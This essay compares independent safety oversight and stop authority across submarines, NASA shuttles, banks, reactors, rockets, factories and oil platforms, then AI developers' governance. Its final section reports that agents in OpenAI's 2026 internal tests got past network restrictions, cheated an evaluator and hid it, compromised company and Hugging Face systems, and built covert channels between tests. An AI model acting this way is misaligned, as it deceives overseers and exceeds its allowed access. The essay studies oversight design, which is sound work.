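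The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the Scorpion in 1968, which the SUBSAFE programme had not certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 in those forty years. Orzalli, a former chairman of the committee that oversees SUBSAFE, wrote that the Navy still had not lost a certified submarine after fifty years of the programme.

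That is an impressive record, but the old rate includes the primitive boats of the First World War, and submarines would surely have become safer even without SUBSAFE. The Navy also made the safety office independent only in September 1985, so the first 22 years without a loss can't be evidence for the present three-way split. Around that time, audits and a senior review found complacency, and people were starting to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy tightened the programme without waiting for a loss, partly because the Challenger disaster had made the review more urgent.

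### Columbia

Foam from the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck its left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing its crew of seven.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed foam. It shed foam on most flights anyway, and NASA came to regard the damage as something to repair between missions, much as it had come to accept eroded O-rings. The piece that hit Columbia came from a ramp near one of the struts joining the shuttle to the tank. That ramp had lost foam on at least six earlier flights, but NASA had noticed only four of these losses.

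The sixth loss from the ramp was in October 2002, when a chunk 12 inches long hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing it as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required the agency to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had used that label for every earlier loss they knew about, but this time they instead assigned an "action" to study the cause. The deadline for the study fell after the next launch, and was later postponed until after Columbia's flight as well.

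NASA's headquarters safety office was supposed to be a check on such decisions. At the review before the next launch, it presented an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The board called this "sleight-of-hand". The calculation left out three known foam losses and counted a matching ramp on the other side that had never shed any foam. The board put the chance of foam loss at about 10% per flight. The head of the safety office questioned the reasoning at the review, but only the wording changed, from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk".

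The managers also had a deadline, because NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. This required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. Senior officials denied that there was undue pressure, but many workers told the board that there was, and the board believed the workers. It concluded that the deadline seemed to have influenced the decision about the October foam strike, although it had no direct proof.

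After Columbia's launch, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reported. Managers refused because the engineers had not shown that the pictures were a "mandatory" requirement. The board said the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have proved it. The engineers relied on a computer model instead, although the foam was 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for.

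The engineers' analysis found no threat to the flight, and a group of them told a manager on 27 January that they agreed with it. Most still wanted the photographs but had given up asking. Two days later a senior official accepted a military offer to take pictures, but only at low priority because managers had ruled out any danger. Nobody took any pictures. The safety staff on the teams handling the problem said very little throughout.

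The board compared NASA's arrangements with SUBSAFE and found that they differed on almost every part of separation.

| | SUBSAFE | Shuttle programme in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Programme, technical authority and safety office are separate | One official held four roles across the programme, its centre and headquarters |
| Budget | Fairly well protected from cuts | The programme chose how much safety support to buy |
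| Careers | Experts hold formal warrants | Safety jobs had lost prestige |
| Information | Auditors examine records and hardware themselves | Safety staff could not do detailed analysis of their own |
| Waivers | Need approval from outside the programme | The programme controlled them |

NASA had listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

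After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it never received that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff and paid for them largely with money from the programmes those staff checked. Reviewers repeated the criticism in 1990 and 1999, and in 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent body one of three "keys" needed for any launch.

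The board went further and recommended a technical authority that would set the shuttle's standards and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The aviation journalist Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this plan, the programme's managers could not have downgraded the October foam strike to an "action" on their own.

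### Two no-go votes

NASA responded by making its chief engineer the head of a technical authority. It later set up parallel authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, and paid their staff from outside the programmes' budgets. Some members of the group that oversaw NASA's return to flight argued, in observations that SpaceRef published, that the agency had concentrated on the board's 15 conditions for flying again and missed chances to change how it behaved.

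The new arrangements faced a hard test in 2006, before the shuttle Discovery launched on mission STS-121. The dispute was over the "ice-frost ramps", 37 foam-covered brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. SpaceNews reported that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had decided in April to fly with the existing ramps while engineers looked for a better design. He had a reasonable argument, because a large chunk had blown off a redesigned ramp in a wind tunnel, while the old design had shed only a little foam. But according to Spaceflight Now, engineers could not prove that the old ramps would never shed a dangerous piece. One group of propulsion engineers, quoted in NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), rated the risk "probable" and unacceptable.

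At the final review in June, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go". Griffin disagreed with the rating and approved the launch. Spaceflight Now reported that Discovery became the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally placed in its "unacceptable risk" category. It launched on 4 July and returned safely.

Neither O'Connor nor Scolese tried to block the flight. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) describes handwritten notes on the flight certificate in which they said they did not oppose Griffin's decision. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station and wait for rescue. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006), they said they would have redesigned the ramps first but expected the crew to return safely.

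This was a clear improvement on 2003. The safety chief opposed the programme instead of supplying it with a reassuring figure, his objection reached the administrator in writing, and Griffin had to accept the risk openly and under his own name. But the two votes were only advisory. In the Navy's process, either objector could have held the submarine in port until someone resolved the problem. At NASA, the separation ended with the administrator, because Griffin was responsible for the schedule and the budget as well as for safety. In any organisation, someone has to have authority over all three, and a good arrangement places that authority high up and makes its use easy to see.

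The rescue plan also had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would probably have launched with the old ramp. NASA expected to need several more flights before it could introduce a better one. Discovery's return is weak evidence of who was right, just as the safe flights before Challenger were.

### Starliner

In 2024 it was easier for NASA to decide against bringing two astronauts home in Boeing's Starliner capsule because they could wait on the space station. The capsule had carried them there on 5 June for a test flight of 8 to 14 days, but several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that it could bring them home. In August NASA decided that the uncertainty was too great and that the capsule would return empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule after about nine months on the station.

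The crew's refuge had made it easier for NASA to accept a risky launch in 2006. In 2024 it helped NASA refuse a risky return, because the astronauts could be kept alive until another spacecraft collected them. NASA had to decide before it knew how the thrusters would perform, so the empty capsule's landing does not show that the refusal was a mistake.

The investigation NASA ordered afterwards was much more critical of the rest of the mission. According to NASA's statement in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), hardware failures, gaps in testing, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" had combined to create risks inconsistent with its standards for human spaceflight. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, also used for Challenger and Columbia. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that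 the investigators blamed NASA's own leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that poor decisions had let Starliner launch with a crew even though its thrusters had already had problems on uncrewed flights. Particle News' *NASA Designates Boeing’s Crewed Starliner Test a Type A Mishap* adds that wanting to keep two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational choices. This resembles schedule pressure, except that NASA was protecting a policy rather than a date. The technical authorities were in place throughout but did not prevent the launch, although NASA made the safer choice once the astronauts had somewhere else to stay.

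### What the measurements show

Large accidents are too rare to show reliably which kind of organisation prevents them, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited one comparison of rocket launches with and without an independent check. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with no stake in cost or schedule, checks rockets for the US Air Force and gives it a formal letter when one is ready to launch. The failure rate was 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches. The check may not explain the whole difference, because the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets and spent more on each launch.

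Banks provide far more data, because they decide every year whether to keep supporting borrowers in trouble. A bank that admits a loan is failing has to set money aside for the loss and eventually write it off, so a manager who approved the loan may prefer to delay admitting it.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested whether new managers would be quicker to acknowledge bad loans. They followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that after senior managers left, banks set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off. This fits Staw's laboratory finding that people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves.

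However, Staw and colleagues could not assign managers to banks at random. A board may dismiss an executive because it already knows that the loans are bad, so the bad loans may have caused the turnover. New managers also have a reason to write loans off quickly, since their predecessors get the blame and later results look better. They may write off some loans that would have recovered. The result is good evidence that new managers act differently, but weaker evidence that they judge loans better.

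*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines a bank that tried to reduce escalation. When a borrower's risk rating worsened, the bank monitored the lending decisions more closely or gave them to someone else. Both measures reduced escalation, but some lenders avoided the extra scrutiny by resisting the downgrade. NASA's managers did something similar in October 2002 when they declined to call the foam strike an anomaly. In both cases, the people under review controlled the label that triggered the review, which is a strong argument for having someone else apply it. The bank did not choose at random which borrowers got closer attention, so the study can't reliably estimate how much that attention helped.

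Changing the manager removes one person's attachment to a decision, but a permanent risk officer is supposed to resist later bad decisions too. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using details such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored highly in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and had lower downside risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

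The 2013 journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher score one year had a lower risk of extreme losses the next, and they earned a higher return on their assets. The higher return matters because an obvious objection to a strong risk officer is that the bank will make less money.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between banks but not the effect of other changes within a bank. A board that becomes more cautious may appoint a powerful risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year, and the lending might have fallen without the appointment. To separate the effect of the appointment from that of the board's caution, researchers would need banks that were required to appoint a risk officer.

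### What separation can cost

People who leave a project to judge it soon know less about it than those who stay. The board found that safety staff at NASA could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information. Giving them a veto would not have solved this, because a poorly informed official may use a veto at the wrong time or be too unsure of the facts to use it at all.

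The Navy gives this authority to the engineers who know the subject best. Its technical experts write the standards, so they understand what a waiver would give up. Naval Reactors, the organisation that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, regularly moves its headquarters staff into field jobs to keep their knowledge current. Its director serves for at least eight years and so has less reason to fear an impatient programme manager. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

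All this takes a lot of skilled people, and a government or company looking for savings can weaken a safety body without overruling it. The Shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, and NASA cut its mandatory inspections by more than half. Sullivan told Congress that his Navy command had hired over 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that he was still worried about having enough to check submarine work properly. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, a psychology paper, also describes outside oversight and divided responsibility in general as expensive and prone to side effects.

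Safety staff can also become too close to the people they check. The board worried about this at the Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors worked inside the division that prepared shuttles for launch. A separate budget would help, but it would not stop inspectors from adopting their colleagues' assumptions after years of working on the same spacecraft. But the headquarters safety office was some distance from the programme and still produced the 99% estimate.

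Line managers may also stop worrying about safety once it is somebody else's job. A test manager who expects the safety engineer to catch any problem may look less hard himself, and if she assumes that he is looking, neither of them is checking properly. Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, presented central authority and clear accountability as foundations of Naval Reactors' success, and said that everyone there was expected to speak up when something seemed wrong. The Columbia board likewise noted that the engineers who own the technical requirements at Naval Reactors are responsible for safety, rather than a separate inspection office.

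SUBSAFE deals with this by requiring the programme manager to attest personally that the submarine is safe, even after the other two groups have approved the evidence. The manager can't blame the safety office for failing to object, and still can't send the submarine to sea without that office's consent.

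## Automatic shutdown, independent kill authority and the right to stop work

The Navy can take weeks to decide whether a submarine is fit to sail. A reactor losing its cooling or a rocket veering towards a town leaves no time to deliberate, so an automatic system or a person outside the project can stop it at once. Some factories and oil companies also give the workers nearest the danger the power to stop work. These stops do not need a manager's approval, but people have still managed to bypass them.

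### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor protection system shuts down, or "trips", a nuclear reactor when a measurement passes a set limit. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) describes the system used in American reactors built by Westinghouse. In a typical plant, four sensors measure the pressure of the cooling water, and each feeds a switch that changes state if the pressure goes too high. The switches send their signals to two separate sets of circuits. If at least two of the four sensors detect high pressure, each set opens its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker cuts the power to the machinery holding up the control rods, which then drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. One of the coils in each breaker needs electricity to keep the breaker closed, so losing power to that coil also shuts the reactor down.

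Changing the limit on a single sensor only trades missed stops for false ones, but voting among several sensors can reduce both. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe occasions, and the sensors fail independently. A system that needs two votes out of three makes a mistake only if at least two sensors are wrong together. If q is the error rate of one sensor, the chance of that is

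3q²(1 − q) + q³,

which is about 0.03% when q is 1%. The same formula applies to misses and to false alarms.

| Votes needed to stop | Real dangers missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

A fourth sensor also lets technicians take one out of service for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting.

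These figures are too optimistic because sensors often fail for the same reason. Suppose one miss in ten comes from a cause that affects all three sensors, such as a technician calibrating them wrongly. The two-out-of-three system would then miss about 0.12% of real dangers, four times as many as before. Adding a fourth sensor with the same wrong calibration would hardly help.

Shared causes dominate in real reactors too. Eide and colleagues estimated that the Westinghouse system would fail to shut down a reactor automatically about once in 45,000 attempts, and that shared causes accounted for about 95% of that risk. No complete failure happened during the twelve years they studied, so they calculated the estimate from the failure rates of individual parts. Almost half the risk came from a pair of electronic cards, one in each set of circuits. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards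 at one plant, but staff found the fault before restarting the reactor.

Shutting the reactor down by hand bypasses these cards, which reduces the estimated chance of failure by about three-quarters. A manual switch is therefore a valuable backup if it works differently from the automatic system. At the Salem plant in 1983, the coils that should have automatically opened the breakers failed. Each breaker had a second opening mechanism, but only the operators' manual switch could trigger it. Plants later connected the automatic system to that mechanism as well.

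Two-out-of-three voting between safety controllers does not prevent every false stop. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when only one of its three controllers failed. The turbine should have kept running, but voting works only while the controllers stay synchronised and can communicate. When either condition fails, engineers usually prefer the system to stop.

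### Chernobyl

Before Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, its operators had blocked an automatic shutdown trip. They were testing whether a turbine cut off from its steam could power an emergency cooling pump as it slowed, until the diesel generators took over. Earlier tests had failed, and the grid dispatcher had delayed this one by about nine hours. The plan was to run the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. Its power had fallen to 30 megawatts, and even with most of the control rods pulled out of the core, the operators could raise it only to 200.

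At Chernobyl, cutting off steam to the last working turbine would normally have tripped the reactor, but the operators had blocked that trip so that they could repeat the test if necessary. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (September 1986) called this a key violation and concluded that the trip would have shut the reactor down safely when the test began. The report was based on what Soviet experts had told the agency.

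The same advisory group withdrew much of this six years later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The plant's normal procedures had required operators to block the trip at such low power. Letting it act might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because the control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, which briefly strengthened the reaction there. Almost every rod was raised when the operators finally ordered an emergency shutdown, so the shutdown probably helped to blow up the reactor.

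Engineers had discovered this effect at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. Apparently, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The revision makes Chernobyl a poor example of reckless operators defeating a sound safety device, but it does not clear the operators. They started the test far below the planned power and changed the procedure on the spot. They had also disconnected the emergency cooling system for the test, with the chief engineer's permission, and left it that way for about eleven hours while the reactor ran at half power. The IAEA thinks the disconnection did not affect the accident but showed how lightly staff took the plant's protection systems.

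The operators also let the control-rod capacity in the core fall below the required minimum. In its 1986 account, the IAEA said they should have shut the reactor down as soon as they saw the figure. By 1992 it thought they had probably not known the figure during the critical part of the test. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes, and no automatic shutdown was tied to the result. The operators also thought the minimum was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that going below it made the reactor unstable.

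Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, disputed the revised account's explanation of what happened in the cooling water. He had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, so he knew the reactor well but had an obvious interest in who was blamed.

Blocking an automatic shutdown at Chernobyl took little more than connecting a wire between two accessible terminals. Reactors of this type later got a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection, and a rule prohibited bypassing it while the reactor was producing power. Plants also modified the control rods. Without that change, the shutdown system could itself have caused an accident, even if it had been harder to bypass.

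### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency. Uber had restricted its own system and switched off Volvo's whenever the car drove itself.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements each time. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

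Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second at that point, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's permitted maximum as soon as it recognised the danger could have cut the impact speed to around 20 mph, if the brakes had responded quickly.

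Volvo's own system might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the woman in 17 out of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. This engineering problem was real but solvable, since Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving after the crash. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports that Uber had told investigators it disabled emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic driving.

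Uber was relying on the human operator to brake instead. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. To avoid false stops, Uber had left emergency braking to someone who had little to do for most of the journey and was likely to stop paying attention.

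### The officer who can destroy a rocket

The Chernobyl operators and Uber's engineers could disable safety devices because the devices belonged to their own operations. In the United States, a rocket's mission team has traditionally had no such control over the range safety officer, who can destroy the rocket in flight without the team's consent. The officer has independent kill authority, meaning the power to end a project's operation from outside the project.

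At Cape Canaveral, the officer works for the range's operations group, not its safety office, and represents the range commander directly, according to doc.surf's *Range safety*. Space Systems Command (2022) makes the commander responsible for keeping rockets within the safety boundaries. For US government launches, the commander or a delegate approves the flight rules beforehand. Only the commander or the vice commander may waive a requirement that affects public safety. In the payoff model, the officer gains almost nothing from a successful flight. An officer who destroys a healthy rocket will still have to justify the decision.

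The officer's displays show where the rocket is and where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. A map marks destruct lines that this landing point must not cross, with gaps called gates through which a rocket flying normally may pass. According to NASA's history *Moonport*, a destruct signal on the Apollo rockets first cut off fuel to the engines and then set off small charges that split the tanks. The fuel would then burn up before the wreckage hit the ground.

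Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* that officers often have only seconds to decide. The flight rules make this possible because people debate acceptable risk before the launch. One standard at Cape Canaveral allowed an average of 30 casualties per million launches, and another allowed a one-in-a-million chance of harming any particular person. But the National Academies found that the lines far from the launch site came from a policy of avoiding flight over inhabited land whenever possible, not directly from these figures. That policy was stricter, and moving the gates near Africa closer to the launch site could have reduced launch delays.

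Range safety has produced both kinds of error. According to Aerospace America, a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017 after losing contact with the rocket. A programming error in ground equipment had caused the loss of contact. The decision was reasonable given what the officer knew, but the company lost its rocket as a result.

A failure to stop did much more harm in February 1996, when a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds may have died. The rocket carried a destruct system, but a retired US Air Force officer told the magazine that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. If he is right, someone weighed the villagers' lives against the launch organisation's own property,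 which is the kind of choice an independent officer exists to prevent.

### When the rocket makes the decision

In 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Cape Canaveral with an automatic system in place of the officer. An onboard computer compares the flight with programmed limits and can order the rocket's destruction within milliseconds, whereas a person typically takes three to five seconds. If the predicted landing point is moving at 2 kilometres a second, it travels 8 kilometres during a four-second decision. The computer also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon, out of reach of the range's antennas.

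With a computer in place of the officer, nobody on the ground can hesitate or give in to a plea for a few more seconds, but SpaceX builds and carries the device that is supposed to stop its own rocket. The independent check now happens before launch, when outsiders review the limits, the software and the explosives, and the public depends on that review. For commercial flights, the FAA is largely responsible for it.

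SpaceX's first full Starship flight, in April 2023, showed why the explosives need checking too. The rocket went out of control and began to tumble. Its computer correctly triggered the destruct system and the detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said it had taken "way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the rocket needed a longer explosive cord. The force of the air probably helped to break it up as it fell.

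The wreckage landed in the Gulf of Mexico, but a 40-second delay just after lift-off could have been disastrous. The signal, the interpretation and the decision had all worked, but the physical act had failed. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) cited 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the safety system. SpaceX had to show that it had completed those affecting public safety before it could fly again. The FAA could enforce this because the launch licence covered only one flight.

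### Toyota's cord

Machines and range officers watch for anticipated dangers, but a worker may notice something nobody thought to measure, such as a strange smell or a bolt that feels loose. The best-known way of letting workers act on what they notice is Toyota's andon cord, a rope along the assembly line that any worker can pull. Some Toyota plants now use buttons instead.

When a worker pulls the cord, their station lights up on a board, a tune plays, and a team leader comes over to help. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of that stage. If the worker and leader have solved the problem by then, the leader cancels the call and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they solve it. Afterwards the team looks for the cause so that the fault does not return.

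Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that a worker typically pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Most false alarms therefore meant only a short walk for a team leader. Frequent pulls give everyone practice, and supervisors learn to treat a pull as ordinary. By the time a worker finds a serious problem, he has pulled the cord hundreds of times without getting into trouble.

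How managers respond when a worker pulls the stop cord matters more than the cord itself. At General Motors' old factory in Fremont, California, workers understood that they should almost never stop the line. Toyota and General Motors reopened the factory as a joint venture in 1984, rehired most of the same workers and gave them a cord to stop the line. Quality improved greatly, but the new managers also changed much else, including training, job security and the way teams worked, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord. Still, the change shows that workers who rarely stopped the line under one management can learn to do it under another.

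Car factories can easily let workers stop the line because a short stop costs little, the worker can usually point to the fault, and the line restarts within minutes.

### Stop-work authority in the oil industry

Many oil companies tell every worker, including contractors, that they may halt any job that looks unsafe. This is called stop-work authority, and US regulations have required offshore operators to provide it since 2013. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had it in 2010, but nobody used it after the abnormal pressure readings.

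A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012 shows how the right to stop work can go unused even when people are worried. Workers found a leaking pipe and spent more than two hours trying to deal with it while the unit kept running. The pipe then burst and surrounded 19 workers with flammable vapour. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that some of those present had recommended shutting the unit down but left the final decision to managers, although they had the formal authority to order a shutdown themselves.

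Workers' reluctance to stop work is understandable. Shutting down a refinery unit can be expensive and has its own dangers, and a worker who can't prove that a pipe is about to burst may doubt his judgement when more senior people seem calm. If ten people are standing around a leak, each may assume that someone better qualified will speak up. An airline first officer who could call for a go-around faces a similar problem with a captain, but the rules usually give him a numerical limit to cite.

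When researchers ask workers why they don't stop work, the workers tend to cite practical obstacles as well as fear. "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done" (Weber and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2018) examines these obstacles. Workers often deal with a hazard by changing how they do the job instead of formally stopping it. A low number of recorded stops may therefore mean that workers are afraid, that they are solving problems informally, or that the work is safe. Interviews can't show how many accidents workers would have prevented by stopping more often.

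A company can make the right to stop work more useful by borrowing from Toyota. A worker could first call for a brief pause and a second opinion, which is much easier to ask for than the shutdown of a refinery. The job then stops unless the experts can show within a fixed time that it is safe to continue, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to carry on.

### Piper Alpha

A gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, caused an explosion and fires that killed 167 people on the evening of 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

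Piper shared an oil pipeline to shore with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Both kept pumping after the explosion, and the pressure in the shared pipeline pushed oil back into the fire on Piper. The managers of the two platforms knew there was an emergency and could have stopped production on their own authority. Claymore's manager continued production for about an hour while he tried to find out more and reach his superiors onshore, although one of his senior staff urged him to shut down.

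Neither manager knew how bad the fire was, because the explosion had wrecked Piper's communications. Claymore's manager seems to have wanted evidence that a shutdown was necessary, but only people on the burning platform could have given it to him. A rule that a platform must stop pumping whenever it loses contact with a connected one would have removed the need for that evidence. Such a rule would cause some unnecessary stops when a radio failed, but these would interrupt production for only a few hours.

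An earlier stop would not have put out every fire, because Piper was also connected to pipelines full of high-pressure gas. The first of these burst about 20 minutes after the explosion. Cutting off the oil promptly might have made the fire less intense and delayed the burst, which could have given people more time to escape.

Piper's crew had also switched off an automatic defence. The firefighting pumps could have sucked in a diver, so the crew set them to manual whenever divers were in the water. That evening, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Cullen found the precaution stricter than necessary, since divers often worked far from the intakes. Like Uber, the crew had removed one danger by accepting another that seemed remote.

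### Speed, false stops and bypass

These ways of stopping have different weaknesses, so an organisation can't simply choose the fastest.

| | Automatic trip | Range safety | Worker's right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually milliseconds to decide and seconds to act | Three to five seconds for a person to decide, milliseconds for a computer | Seconds with a cord, but an hour or never when the danger is uncertain |
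| False stops | Voting reduces them, but some remain | Rare, and each one destroys a rocket | Cheap on a car assembly line, expensive at a refinery |
| Ease of bypass | Easy for insiders with access to the wiring or software | Hard for the mission team once the rocket is flying | Very easy, because people only have to keep quiet |

False stops cause many of the bypasses. Uber delayed its car's braking because of false alarms, and the operators at Chernobyl blocked a trip that would have ended their test. Better sensors and voting make a device more accurate, which gives people less reason to bypass it.

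Some bypasses are unavoidable, since technicians have to test equipment and divers have to work near pumps. A bypass is safer if it needs a second key held by someone outside the job, sets off a visible warning and ends automatically after a fixed time. At Chernobyl, an expiry time would have reconnected the emergency cooling when the dispatcher delayed the test, unless somebody had signed to keep it disconnected for another eleven hours.

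## Who can stop work inside an AI laboratory, and the stops of 2026

An AI training run is physically easy to stop, because staff can pause it and resume later from a saved copy of the model. The hard part is deciding to stop. In 2026 OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times and Anthropic suspended part of its testing. These cases provide some evidence of how AI developers make such decisions.

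### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

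Directors will find it hard to use this authority quickly. They depend largely on the company's managers to tell them about a problem, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser) can do harm within hours.

Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to one person. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether to go ahead. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding but did not need their consent. Since the 2026 rewrite, some risk reports have needed the approval of both bodies. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Like the Navy's technical experts, he knew the subject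 thoroughly, but he also helped lead the work he might have to stop.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils reviewed and approved the plan for dealing with a model that had reached a warning level. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council. A council can draw on more expertise than a single officer, but it is harder to establish afterwards who approved a plan.

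Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a fuller separation in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), adapting a model that banks use. The teams that build and sell AI systems form the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line. They set the rules and challenge those teams. Internal auditors form the third line. They report to the board instead of to management, and check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

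OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's scaling officer do second-line work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that developers also need the third line, internal audit, because poor risk management can go unnoticed and a board otherwise hears mostly from the managers it is supposed to oversee. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors. But the auditors would need to understand the technology and could not stop anything themselves. The British bank HBOS had all three lines of defence on paper but still had to be rescued in 2008.

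### From a strange signal to a halt

An auditor might have helped OpenAI in May 2026, when its engineers saw the unauthorised traffic but did not understand it until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the events from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps.

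Before anyone had interpreted the signal correctly, OpenAI removed a channel that the agents were using to communicate between supposedly separate tests. This dealt with one symptom, but OpenAI restarted the tests without knowing the cause, and the agents built another channel within days.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on the internal use of its most capable models and their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities.

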